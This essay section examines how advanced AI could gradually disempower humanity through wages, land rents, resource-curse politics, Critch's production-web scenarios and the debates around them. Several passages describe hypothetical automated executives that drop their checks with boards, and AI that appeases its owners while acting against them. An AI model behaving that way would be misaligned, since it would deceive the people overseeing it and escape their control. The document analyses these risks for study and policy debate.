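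Machines also need electricity, water and roads, so their owners would keep some networks running. The services most at risk are those machines don't need, such as grocery wholesalers, pharmacies and sewers in residential districts. Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to be gradual and uneven. Goods that take a lot of land or energy to produce would become more expensive first, and some would eventually become unavailable, while entertainment might be almost free. They say people might also lose any part in economic decisions because markets would move too fast for them to follow. They compare this to the position of cattle on an industrial farm, although the cattle are fed.

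### Would people still be able to earn a living?

Albrecht's argument from comparative advantage implies that people would always have some work worth doing. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026) that this work could also pay well. As society gets richer, the best uses of AI become more valuable, so using AI for a job that a person could do means giving up more value elsewhere. A human doctor could then charge more, even if the AI were better at medicine.

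The argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. Smith thinks the supply of computing power is such a limit, because people don't need it to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the only constraint on making more AI, he writes, companies might bid the price of energy so high that people could not afford fuel or food. He doesn't think this is likely, partly because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years for reasons unrelated to energy. He also expects governments to intervene, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and power.

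Expensive chip factories may well protect wages for years, but they would offer much less protection once machines could build the factories. A machine economy would have to reach that point to become self-sufficient.

Korinek gave a more basic answer in an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from a trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either gains enough to live on. For example, somebody who would earn nothing alone gains by trading with machines for a dollar a day, but may still starve on that income.

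Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay by Matthew Barnett, shows how wages could fall that far. Barnett uses a production function with land in it. With illustrative figures for the exponents, it is

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is machinery and buildings, and *W* is land. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which here is 0.6 × *Y* ÷ *L*. Suppose AI systems can do any job, so each one counts as a worker, and they raise *L* a thousandfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall to 6% of their old level because there are far too few factories and tools for so many workers. If *K* also grows a thousandfold, wages only halve, and doubling *A* would restore them. Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages rising for many years, but not for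 ever, because technology must eventually approach physical limits.

In the past, starvation set a floor under wages because employers had to pay more when workers died. AI workers would remove this floor. Firms could keep adding them as long as each one brought in more than it cost to run, which might be much less than a person's upkeep.

Food is a harder problem than other goods because it takes land. In this formula, workers, both human and machine, receive 60% of output and landowners receive 10%. If people are one in *n* workers, their wages come to 60% ÷ *n* of output. Suppose farming needs a third of all land by value, so its rent is 3.3% of output. Once *n* passes 18, total human wages would not cover the rent on the farmland. Better technology in general doesn't help, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Growing the same food on a tenth as much land would help,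 but only until *n* reached 180.

This calculation assumes that machines could use farmland as profitably as any other land. At present they can't, since solar farms and data centres work well in deserts. The result also depends on AI workers multiplying faster than farmers improve their yields. But the calculation shows why economists reach different conclusions about wages. In Restrepo's model, wages tend towards the cost of the computing that would do the same work, yet average wages never fall below their level before AI. People in that model don't compete with machines for land, so they could always keep producing what they produced before.

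Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He didn't derive these figures from the model.

Maxwell Tabarrok reports in *What About The Horses* (2025) that the decline of horses was one of the most common objections to his claim that AI would not make human labour worthless. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960. Smith points out that horse feed was getting cheaper at the time. Horse numbers fell because stables took up city land and grooms' time that people could use more profitably. The horses could not prevent this because people owned both them and the land.

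### Could people live on property and votes?

Barnett doesn't expect destitution. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that wages could collapse while nearly everyone became much richer, because people also receive dividends, rent, pensions and welfare payments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, so they have a reason to present this future attractively. They calculate that if American output grew tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion, which is more than the country now produces in a year but about 13% of the enlarged total.

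People who own almost nothing might starve even as output rises, and worldwide they are a large group. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of all wealth and receives about 8% of all income. If wages disappeared and income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorest half's share of income would fall to 2%. Output would have to quadruple before they were, on average, as well off as they are now. If output grew tenfold, they would be two and a half times as well off on average, but many of them own nothing and would receive nothing, and much of what the others own is a house or a small plot of land.

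Supporting everyone would therefore take some redistribution, though it need not be expensive. The table shows the cost of paying eight billion people enough to reach each of three World Bank standards if they had no other income. Costs are in 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. Measured the same way, world output is about $180 trillion a year.

| Standard | Yearly cost | Share of today's output | Share of an output ten times as large |
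|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty line, $3 a day | $9 trillion | 5% | 0.5% |
| Poverty line for upper-middle-income countries, $8.30 a day | $24 trillion | 13% | 1.3% |
| "Prosperity" standard, $28 a day | $82 trillion | 45% | 4.5% |

A decent living probably costs somewhere between the second and third of these. Rising food and energy prices would increase that cost, so the physical quantities matter too. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, with efficient buildings and equipment, people could live decently on about 15 gigajoules of energy each a year. For eight billion people, that is about a fifth of today's energy supply, and it would be 2% of a supply ten times as large. Land can't grow in the same way, but in the formula above, the rent on all the world's farmland stays at 3.3% of output however large output becomes. An economy ten times as productive could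 easily afford to feed everyone, even at the prices machines would pay.

Whether people became destitute as output rose would depend on who could claim a share of it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, expect democracies to redistribute, because voters don't want to starve and the people losing their jobs would be a majority. Redistribution would also give people money to spend, so companies would still have a reason to grow food and run pharmacies. If one private company owned all the AI, they argue, voters would find it politically easy to tax the company heavily or take it over.

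This is the best reason to doubt that a rich democracy would let its citizens become destitute, but it depends on governments still obeying voters and owners still obeying governments. Patel writes in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that once AI outcompetes people economically, people's entire stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

People also can't vote on taxes in other countries, so a Bangladeshi garment worker who loses her job to a robot in Texas can't vote to tax the robot's owner. Korinek told Pethokoukis that poor countries are more vulnerable because they mainly have cheap labour to sell, and that compensating their workers would be very difficult. Rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. Even if world output grew tenfold, keeping everyone just above the extreme poverty line would cost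 half of 1% of it. Not everyone in poor countries would need outside help, but those who did would depend on unusually generous foreign aid.

### What happened in countries that live on oil?

States and companies invest in people's education and health partly because educated, healthy people produce more. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that this investment would no longer bring a financial return if AI did the producing. They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, and Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in this position.

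The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared two such countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers thought would keep them in power. They expect oil-rich rulers by default to enrich themselves and a few allies, and to spend on the wider population mainly when they feel threatened.

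Citizens of the small Gulf monarchies do very well. According to Barnett and colleagues, migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, while Qatari citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They suggest that all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens, with machines in place of the migrants. But the Qatari state chooses who counts as a citizen, and most residents aren't citizens. Qatar shows that a government can support people whose work it doesn't need while excluding most of the population from that support.

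Norway, the usual democratic exception, taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and has an oil fund of about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per person. But it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Most Norwegians also work in other industries and pay substantial taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people's labour.

One critic of the essays objected that the common comparison between Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo can't show what oil or minerals do to a country, because the two differ in too many ways. Economists also dispute parts of the resource curse. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, finds that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing. That finding is relevant to growth but is little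 evidence of how a government treats people it doesn't need.

Another critic thought that such economic pressures were too weak and slow to matter much, and worried more about coups, propaganda and lobbying that use AI. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic importance. They accepted that propaganda is a separate threat, which their essays mention only in passing. They also agreed that selection pressure is often slow, but argued that AI could speed up the events through which selection works.

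Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with oil states for a different reason. The original theory was about money from abroad that a government could collect with the help of very few citizens. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to tax those citizens, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. This argument is persuasive if ownership is widespread. If a handful of people owned nearly all the AI, a strike would protect only those owners, and everyone else would have to rely on elections.

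Oil states are weaker evidence than they first appear that people could become destitute while output rises. Equatorial Guinea's population was already poor when output soared, and its rulers failed to lift it out of poverty. Taking schools, pensions and hospitals away from people who are used to them would probably provoke much more resistance than failing to provide them.

### What do pay, prices and jobs show so far?

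Workers in the United States are receiving a record low share of income. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share at the same time (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

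A second official measure also fell to a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in November that labour's share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War before it began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Much of the fall therefore came before companies had AI that could do office work.

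Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, labour's share has to fall by about one percentage point a year before average pay stops growing. Since 2001 it has fallen by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points a year, so average pay has been able to rise, although an average can hide large losses for some workers. At that pace, labour's share would take more than a century to reach zero. But Korinek warns in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that wages could fall much faster if the last essential tasks became automated. He expects automation to raise wages until it reaches some threshold and then make them collapse, so steady or rising pay is weak evidence that wages won't fall later.

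Prices give the most direct evidence of machines outbidding people. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price it paid for most of its region rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase. In New Jersey, regulators announced that household electricity bills would rise by 17 to 20% in June 2025. A typical American household spends about 2% of its income on electricity, so that increase costs it less than 0.5% of its income. The increase hurts poor families more, but it is very far from making them destitute.

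Memory chips have become scarce for the same reason. The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. It also expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. This resembles both mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe, since data centre operators are outbidding phone makers for chips and the makers are giving up on their poorest customers. Losing a cheap model is a real hardship for people who bank or find work by phone, but they can put off replacing a phone for much longer than they can go without food. The chip shortage should also ease when manufacturers have built more factories, but a shortage of land can't be solved by producing more of it.

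The evidence on how AI affects young workers' employment is mixed. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, cites payroll data showing that early-career employment had fallen in jobs more exposed to AI, but he cautions that the evidence as a whole does not point one way. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers in general. The Banque de France reported in October that French firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but it found no fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

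Even the largest of these effects is a gap between groups of young people in rich countries, many of whom can find other work or get help from their parents or the state. None of the figures shows people losing access to food, shelter or medicine because of AI.

### Could the population shrink without hardship?

Low birth rates could cause a population collapse without anyone going hungry. Women worldwide now have about 2.2 children on average, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly.

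If the average settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would fall by 90% in about 200 years, and from eight billion to one million in about 800. At South Korea's 2024 rate of 0.75, the 90% fall would take about 70 years and the fall to one million about 260. These times are approximate because population size lags behind births. Even the fastest of these declines would give firms decades to automate.

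Little evidence ties low birth rates to automation. Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella studied American regions where factories had installed more industrial robots. Married couples there had fewer children, but unmarried women had more, and the overall birth rate didn't change. Anna Matysiak and colleagues found that in Europe, robots tended to lower birth rates in regions with less educated workers and might raise them in prosperous, better-educated ones. Low birth rates also encourage automation, since ageing countries adopt more robots.

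Kulveit and colleagues note the growing use of AI romantic partners, which might reduce births if people came to prefer them to human ones. Nobody has shown that AI partners are reducing births on a scale that matters, and births in most rich countries had already fallen below replacement level by the 1980s. Low birth rates alone are unlikely to cause extinction. Some communities, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, average about six children per woman, and they would make up a growing share of the population as it shrank.

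## Would competition lead there even if most people objected?

Critch's 2021 production-web scenario describes how an economy with no use for people might develop even though hardly anyone would vote for it. In the scenario, each decision that leads there makes sense to the company or government making it. Critch tells four versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

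### The production web

The first version begins with competing companies developing "management assistants," software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and some firms even replace their chief executives with it.

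The most automated companies can negotiate faster than companies that wait for people, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, which can run without input from any company outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace the remaining staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

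People do well at this stage because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices.

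By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anybody, so less and less of their output goes to people. Eventually they use up or ruin the resources people need to live.

The other versions change who does what, and when.

| Version | What software takes over first | Why banks and governments don't stop it |
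|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies abandon human-run banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper |
| 1d | Deal-making, by organisations that consist only of software | It happens within months, and gifts of houses, food and cars keep people happy |

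In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down. The governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1d is much faster and ends with factories that each build five more a day, so their number doubles about every nine hours. The quickest doubling of industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* takes four months, roughly 300 times as long. Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could unfold, and this version is best read as a thought experiment.

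In every version, competition to produce more pushes people out of one role after another, and the outcome is the same in any order. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep just one member away may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

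If competition works like this, shutting down one reckless company or fixing its software would only let another take its place. Critch values both kinds of intervention but prefers to reduce the competitive pressure. He also thinks some processes of this kind can protect people, and he supports a proposal to have companies compete to provide good regulation.

The four stories illustrate what robustness would mean, but they can't show that real competition is robust in this way, because Critch wrote all four and gave them the same ending. Testing that would take evidence about how much a company gains by removing people and how hard it is for governments to stop it.

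### Critch's forecasts

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a 35% chance that people will lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and die out as a result. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can, and he thought it 80% likely to arrive before the end of 2029. He gave another 50% to extinction by the gradual route, which leaves 15% for survival. On these estimates, if humanity got safely past the first AGI systems, it would still have a 77% chance (50 ÷ 65) of dying out by the gradual route.

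These are personal forecasts, and they have changed a great deal. In the comments on his 2021 post, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He gave a takeover by a single system a chance of about 3% at most. His 2024 forecasts were for slightly different events, but that can't explain a rise from 3% to 35%.

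The gradual route doesn't require most people to agree to it. Critch expects 1 to 10% of people to tolerate an economy that is replacing humanity, an attitude he calls *successionism*. He expects these people to become more powerful than everyone else, until they die out too. Some would be successionists because they think humanity is harmful, see AI as humanity's children, or have fallen in love with an AI. Others would care more about their own short-term goals. They could work together without sharing the same reasons.

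Making AI systems obedient wouldn't solve this problem, because they would also obey successionists. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, accept human extinction in the service of other goals. Those conversations are better evidence than a guess but weaker than a survey, and someone who says humanity deserves to be replaced may never act on that view.

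More importantly, he has to explain how a tenth of humanity or less could prevail over the rest. They would need some lasting advantage, and the obvious candidate is that they could put everything into growth while others spent money keeping people alive and well.

### How much would anyone gain by ignoring people?

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what their users or developers want), argued in the comments on Critch's 2021 post that this advantage is tiny. He accepted that organisations which save and reinvest more will gradually own more, but he thought they would win "very, very slowly". In his example, the average saver reinvests 99% of income and one person reinvests only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that person's share will have fallen by about half.

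The loss is smaller than that if everyone earns the same return on investment. Wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. If the economy grows *G*-fold, average saving is *S* and one person's saving is *s*, that person keeps this fraction of the original share:

fraction kept = G^(s/S − 1)

With Christiano's figures, the saver keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of the original share. The correct loss is therefore 31%, not half, which makes his point stronger. The table shows the results for other saving rates when the average is 99%.

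| Share of income saved | Share kept after tenfold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth | Own wealth after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 69% | 6,900 times as much |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 4,300 times as much |
| 75% | 57% | 11% | 1,100 times as much |
| 25% | 18% | 0.1% | 10 times as much |

The last row is less reassuring because Christiano put today's worldwide saving rate at about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate would lose nearly all their influence, although they would be ten times as rich. They might also have trouble buying food. In the illustration based on Barnett's model, rent on the world's farmland stayed at 3.3% of output however large the economy became, a far larger share than such people would own.

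But people could live very well on a small fraction of an income that large. Suppose one country pays a fixed amount each year to support its population and reinvests everything else, while a rival of the same size reinvests everything. If the support costs a fraction *c* of output at the start, and output is measured in multiples of its starting level, then

first country's output = c + (1 − c) × rival's output

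Bringing everyone up to the World Bank's $8.30-a-day line would cost about 13% of today's world output. A country that paid this would eventually level off at 87% of its rival's size. The more generous $28-a-day standard would cost 45%, and the country would level off at 55%. In both cases the expense becomes trivial as output grows, so competition alone would never force the country to abandon its people. This assumes the price of necessities doesn't rise.

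Christiano's argument is therefore sound for the long run, but most of the gap opens early. At the $28 standard, the first country would already have fallen to 78% of its rival's size by the time the rival had doubled. The rival would end up almost twice as large, which matters if the two might go to war. Christiano thought that war and insecure property rights were the most obvious ways for such competition to cause harm, and that war had typically taken people's wealth much faster than low saving does.

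"Slowly" also refers to the amount of growth, not the number of years. Growing 10,000-fold takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 300 years at 3% growth a year. It would take 16 years if industry doubled every 1.2 years, which is Binder's estimate for present-day methods.

### Could companies and countries agree to slow down?

Critch replied that he agreed about the long-run cost of supporting people. He was worried about the early stages, when companies and countries might fail to agree on limits.

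He imagined two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture begins to favour efficiency over those values, too subtly to alarm the leaders on either side. It makes A more productive, partly by creating fully automated companies. A begins to threaten B, and A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. The two subcultures then cooperate more easily than A and B do, because agreeing to produce more is simpler than agreeing on everything people care about.

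Christiano asked why the efficient subculture would get ahead. People who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence, and they can raise everyone's living standards with a small part of their initial resources. He also doubted that the subcultures would cooperate. If American manufacturers gave Chinese manufacturers their best methods for free, they would lose business to American competitors that sold theirs. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but ordinary companies make such deals too, and his answer doesn't explain why the deals would leave people out.

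They also disagreed about what happens inside a company. In Critch's account, an automated chief executive at first regularly checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to stop checking. Every board wishes the others would keep the checks, but they can't reach an agreement, and competition law may forbid one. The company drifts further from what its owners want, although each step follows their instructions.

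Christiano considered a system clearly misaligned if it kept its owners happy from day to day while taking actions that would kill them. An aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening and hand over the profits when asked. On this view, explaining the production web doesn't require a special theory of competition, because it happens only if companies deploy AI that doesn't do what its owners want. Critch thought alignment was a matter of degree. He expected companies to accept systems that were reliable enough to help them compete, even if they weren't reliable enough to keep humanity safe.

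The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few governments could stop the process. The United States, its allies and China produce most of the world's output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die. Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to nuclear weapons rather than climate change, because their own lives would be at stake.

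A standard result in game theory shows when an agreement to keep human checks could hold. Suppose two rivals earn 10 a year each if both keep the checks, and 6 each if neither does. If only one drops them, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. In any single year, a rival earns more by dropping the checks, whatever the other does. But if the other side will respond by dropping its own checks for good, a rival that drops them gains 4 once and loses 4 every year afterwards. Keeping the checks is the better choice as long as next year's money is worth at least half as much as this year's.

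This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and if one year's lead isn't enough to win outright. Shulman's handful of governments might meet the first condition, since they have spies, inspectors and power over the companies in their territory. Hundreds of companies would find it harder to watch one another. The second condition is more doubtful if industry can double in a year, because a country that cheated for two years could become four times as large.

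Christiano and Shulman make the stronger argument about cost, and Critch never gave a convincing reason why firms that ignore people would grow much faster. His better point is that rivals can unintentionally bring about a bad outcome that all of them had the resources to avoid. The size of that danger depends on whether leaders get truthful warnings in time.

### Slow companies and faster dangers

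A reviewer of Critch's 2021 post objected that all his stories assume efficient companies. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against those that automate. American factories, for example, were slow to electrify. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the factories' mechanical power until about 1920. The delay gave workers and governments time to adapt, but electric motors still replaced steam engines. The reviewer thought that a more careful version of the stories could account for most such delays.

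A commenter on Critch's 2024 essay doubted that industrial change would have time to kill everyone, and Critch partly agreed. He said that any extinction complete by 2035 would most likely come from losing control of an AI system. He includes such cases in his 35% estimate, even when automated industry does the killing. He allows until 2050 for the additional 50%.

Technology capable of replacing all human industry might also save people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson expects people to set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment, with years to make progress while the economy changes. If those systems were even moderately trustworthy, each improvement in alignment would help produce the next, and if they weren't, the main danger would be a deliberate takeover. A long period in which AI can run the economy but is slightly indifferent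 to people may therefore not be stable. Davidson allows that such a period could persist, and that a society might be able to align its AI and choose not to.

### Could people protect the industries that serve them?

Critch's remedy is to keep the human economy rich enough to defend itself. Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group and achieve "regulatory capture", the hold that powerful industries sometimes gain over lawmakers. Hospitals, farms and schools have a commercial reason to want people alive and well. If those industries gained enough from AI over the next few years, they could lobby for laws that keep people involved in production.

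Critch prefers health care to the alternatives partly because it is less likely to worry other countries. Americans would be less alarmed by much better Chinese hospitals than by much better Chinese media. He also thinks caring for patients while respecting their choices is good practice for making AI serve people in general. He has an interest in this view because he co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients research their conditions and prepare for appointments.

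A reader asked how people could keep such a hold on regulators if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that survival almost by definition requires keeping some power. The remedy can therefore help people keep power but not regain it. Another reader thought that machines can multiply so much faster than people that any industry serving only people will soon be too small to matter.

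European farming shows that a small industry can keep strong political protection. It produces between 1 and 2% of the European Union's output but receives about a third of the EU's budget. Farmers get this partly because they can vote and block roads with tractors, and partly because other voters value food and the countryside. Size is therefore not decisive while governments answer to voters, but if they stopped doing so, hospitals would have no special protection.

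Another comment on the essay raised a more basic doubt. It argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power, but they lack agreement that extinction is coming and on what would prevent it. If that is right, better forecasts and honest AI advice might help more than a stronger health-care lobby.

### Can losses in one area spread to others?

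The argument so far has mostly been about markets, but Kulveit and colleagues, in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, think the greater danger is that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together. People influence all three deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to create and spread songs and ideas.

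When the economy, the state or culture goes wrong, people can normally use one of the others to correct it. Voters elect governments that regulate companies, customers boycott firms that offend them, and journalists expose corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken all these checks at once, even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that no longer need workers have more money for lobbying and less reason to fear a strike. A government that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to restrain them. If AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, voters may come to see this as normal and allow more of it.

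Davidson finds the economic part unconvincing as it stands. Like Barnett and colleagues, he argues that people would still have income from property and government payments if wages disappeared. Because they would have most of the money, their spending would also determine which films, news and ideas were profitable to produce. He also doesn't see how "Trump, Xi and lab CEOs" would lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them, since they are few enough that they should be able to coordinate.

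He thinks everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing nearly all of it, or than misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. This is a rough guess from notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is far more pessimistic and puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%.

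Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that those who hold formal power may not hold real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends them. An AI system that served a government department might likewise serve the department's interests rather than the minister's. Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power partly through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If the comparison holds, people would notice that they were losing power, and some would fight to keep it.

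Kulveit also argued that people would depend much more on the state if they lived on property and benefits. Davidson asked why, since the state already enforces property rights. One commenter answered that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but full automation would put everyone in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

Davidson expects that some people would keep control, which is a good reason to doubt that competition would lead to extinction. But he agrees that market forces could strip most people of influence while a small elite did nothing to stop it, and welfare could still collapse for everyone outside that elite.

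### Would people put up with it?

The sociological objection is that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes things worse. In their accounts, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks people are more likely to split into hostile camps, with those who make their living from AI opposing those it has displaced. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change how companies develop it. He calls such a break a "social singularity", which could come before the technology does.

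A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI directly costs people 10% of their influence over each of the three systems, and each point lost in one system costs them *k* more points in each of the other two. People also resist, and win back *r* points for every point they have lost. The total loss in each system is then

10% ÷ (1 − 2k + r)

as long as the part in brackets is above zero. If it isn't, the losses keep feeding on each other until people have no influence left. The figures are invented.

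| How strongly losses spread (*k*) | Total loss without resistance | Total loss with resistance (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.6 | Everything | 33% |

Jedlička is right that leaving out *r* can turn a limited loss into a total one. But Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect *r* to fall over time, because people resist by striking, voting and persuading one another, and they would be losing those powers. If *r* dropped from 0.5 to 0.1 in the last row, people would lose everything.

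Two recent works describe other ways resistance might fade. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never feel a cultural loss as a loss, because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge it. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2026 argument by Subramanyam Sahoo. Sahoo argues that because officials are slower than AI, they hand it more decisions, their own skills then decay, and resisting becomes steadily harder. The essay also questions how well today's institutions serve people. If institutions already serve people badly, Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate the strength of the corrections they hope to preserve.

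But handing over decisions does not necessarily leave people helpless. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the rules or take the job back. By their definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost its influence and has no realistic way to regain it.

#### What past resistance achieved

Jedlička gives the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as an example of organised resistance. He concedes that their direct effect was brief. The government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 in 1833. Farm labourers did better in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that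 the machines did not return on the old scale.

Resistance to automation has also had some recent successes. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and their new contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030. The ban is a direct obstacle to a machine economy, which would need ports, but it has no effect in China, where the port of Qingdao has had a fully automated terminal since 2017. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries for reasons like this. This makes a uniform worldwide collapse less likely, but a machine economy could still develop wherever resistance was weakest.

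The dockworkers won because the ports couldn't run without them. Once machines can do every job, a strike has no effect on output, and opponents have to rely on votes, courts or force. Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments with AI-assisted police could contain a revolt. The kind of resistance Jedlička describes is therefore most effective while people still do essential work, but people also have the fewest grievances then.

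#### What people and governments were doing in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. This is evidence that people are noticing what is happening, at least so far. It can't rule out the slower process in *Memetic Capture*, in which people's standards change along with their circumstances.

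Some of this opposition has targeted data centres, part of the machine economy's physical base. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though most were only delayed. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Fortune reported in October 2026 that they planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Protest has moved or delayed some data centres, but total investment has still grown very fast.

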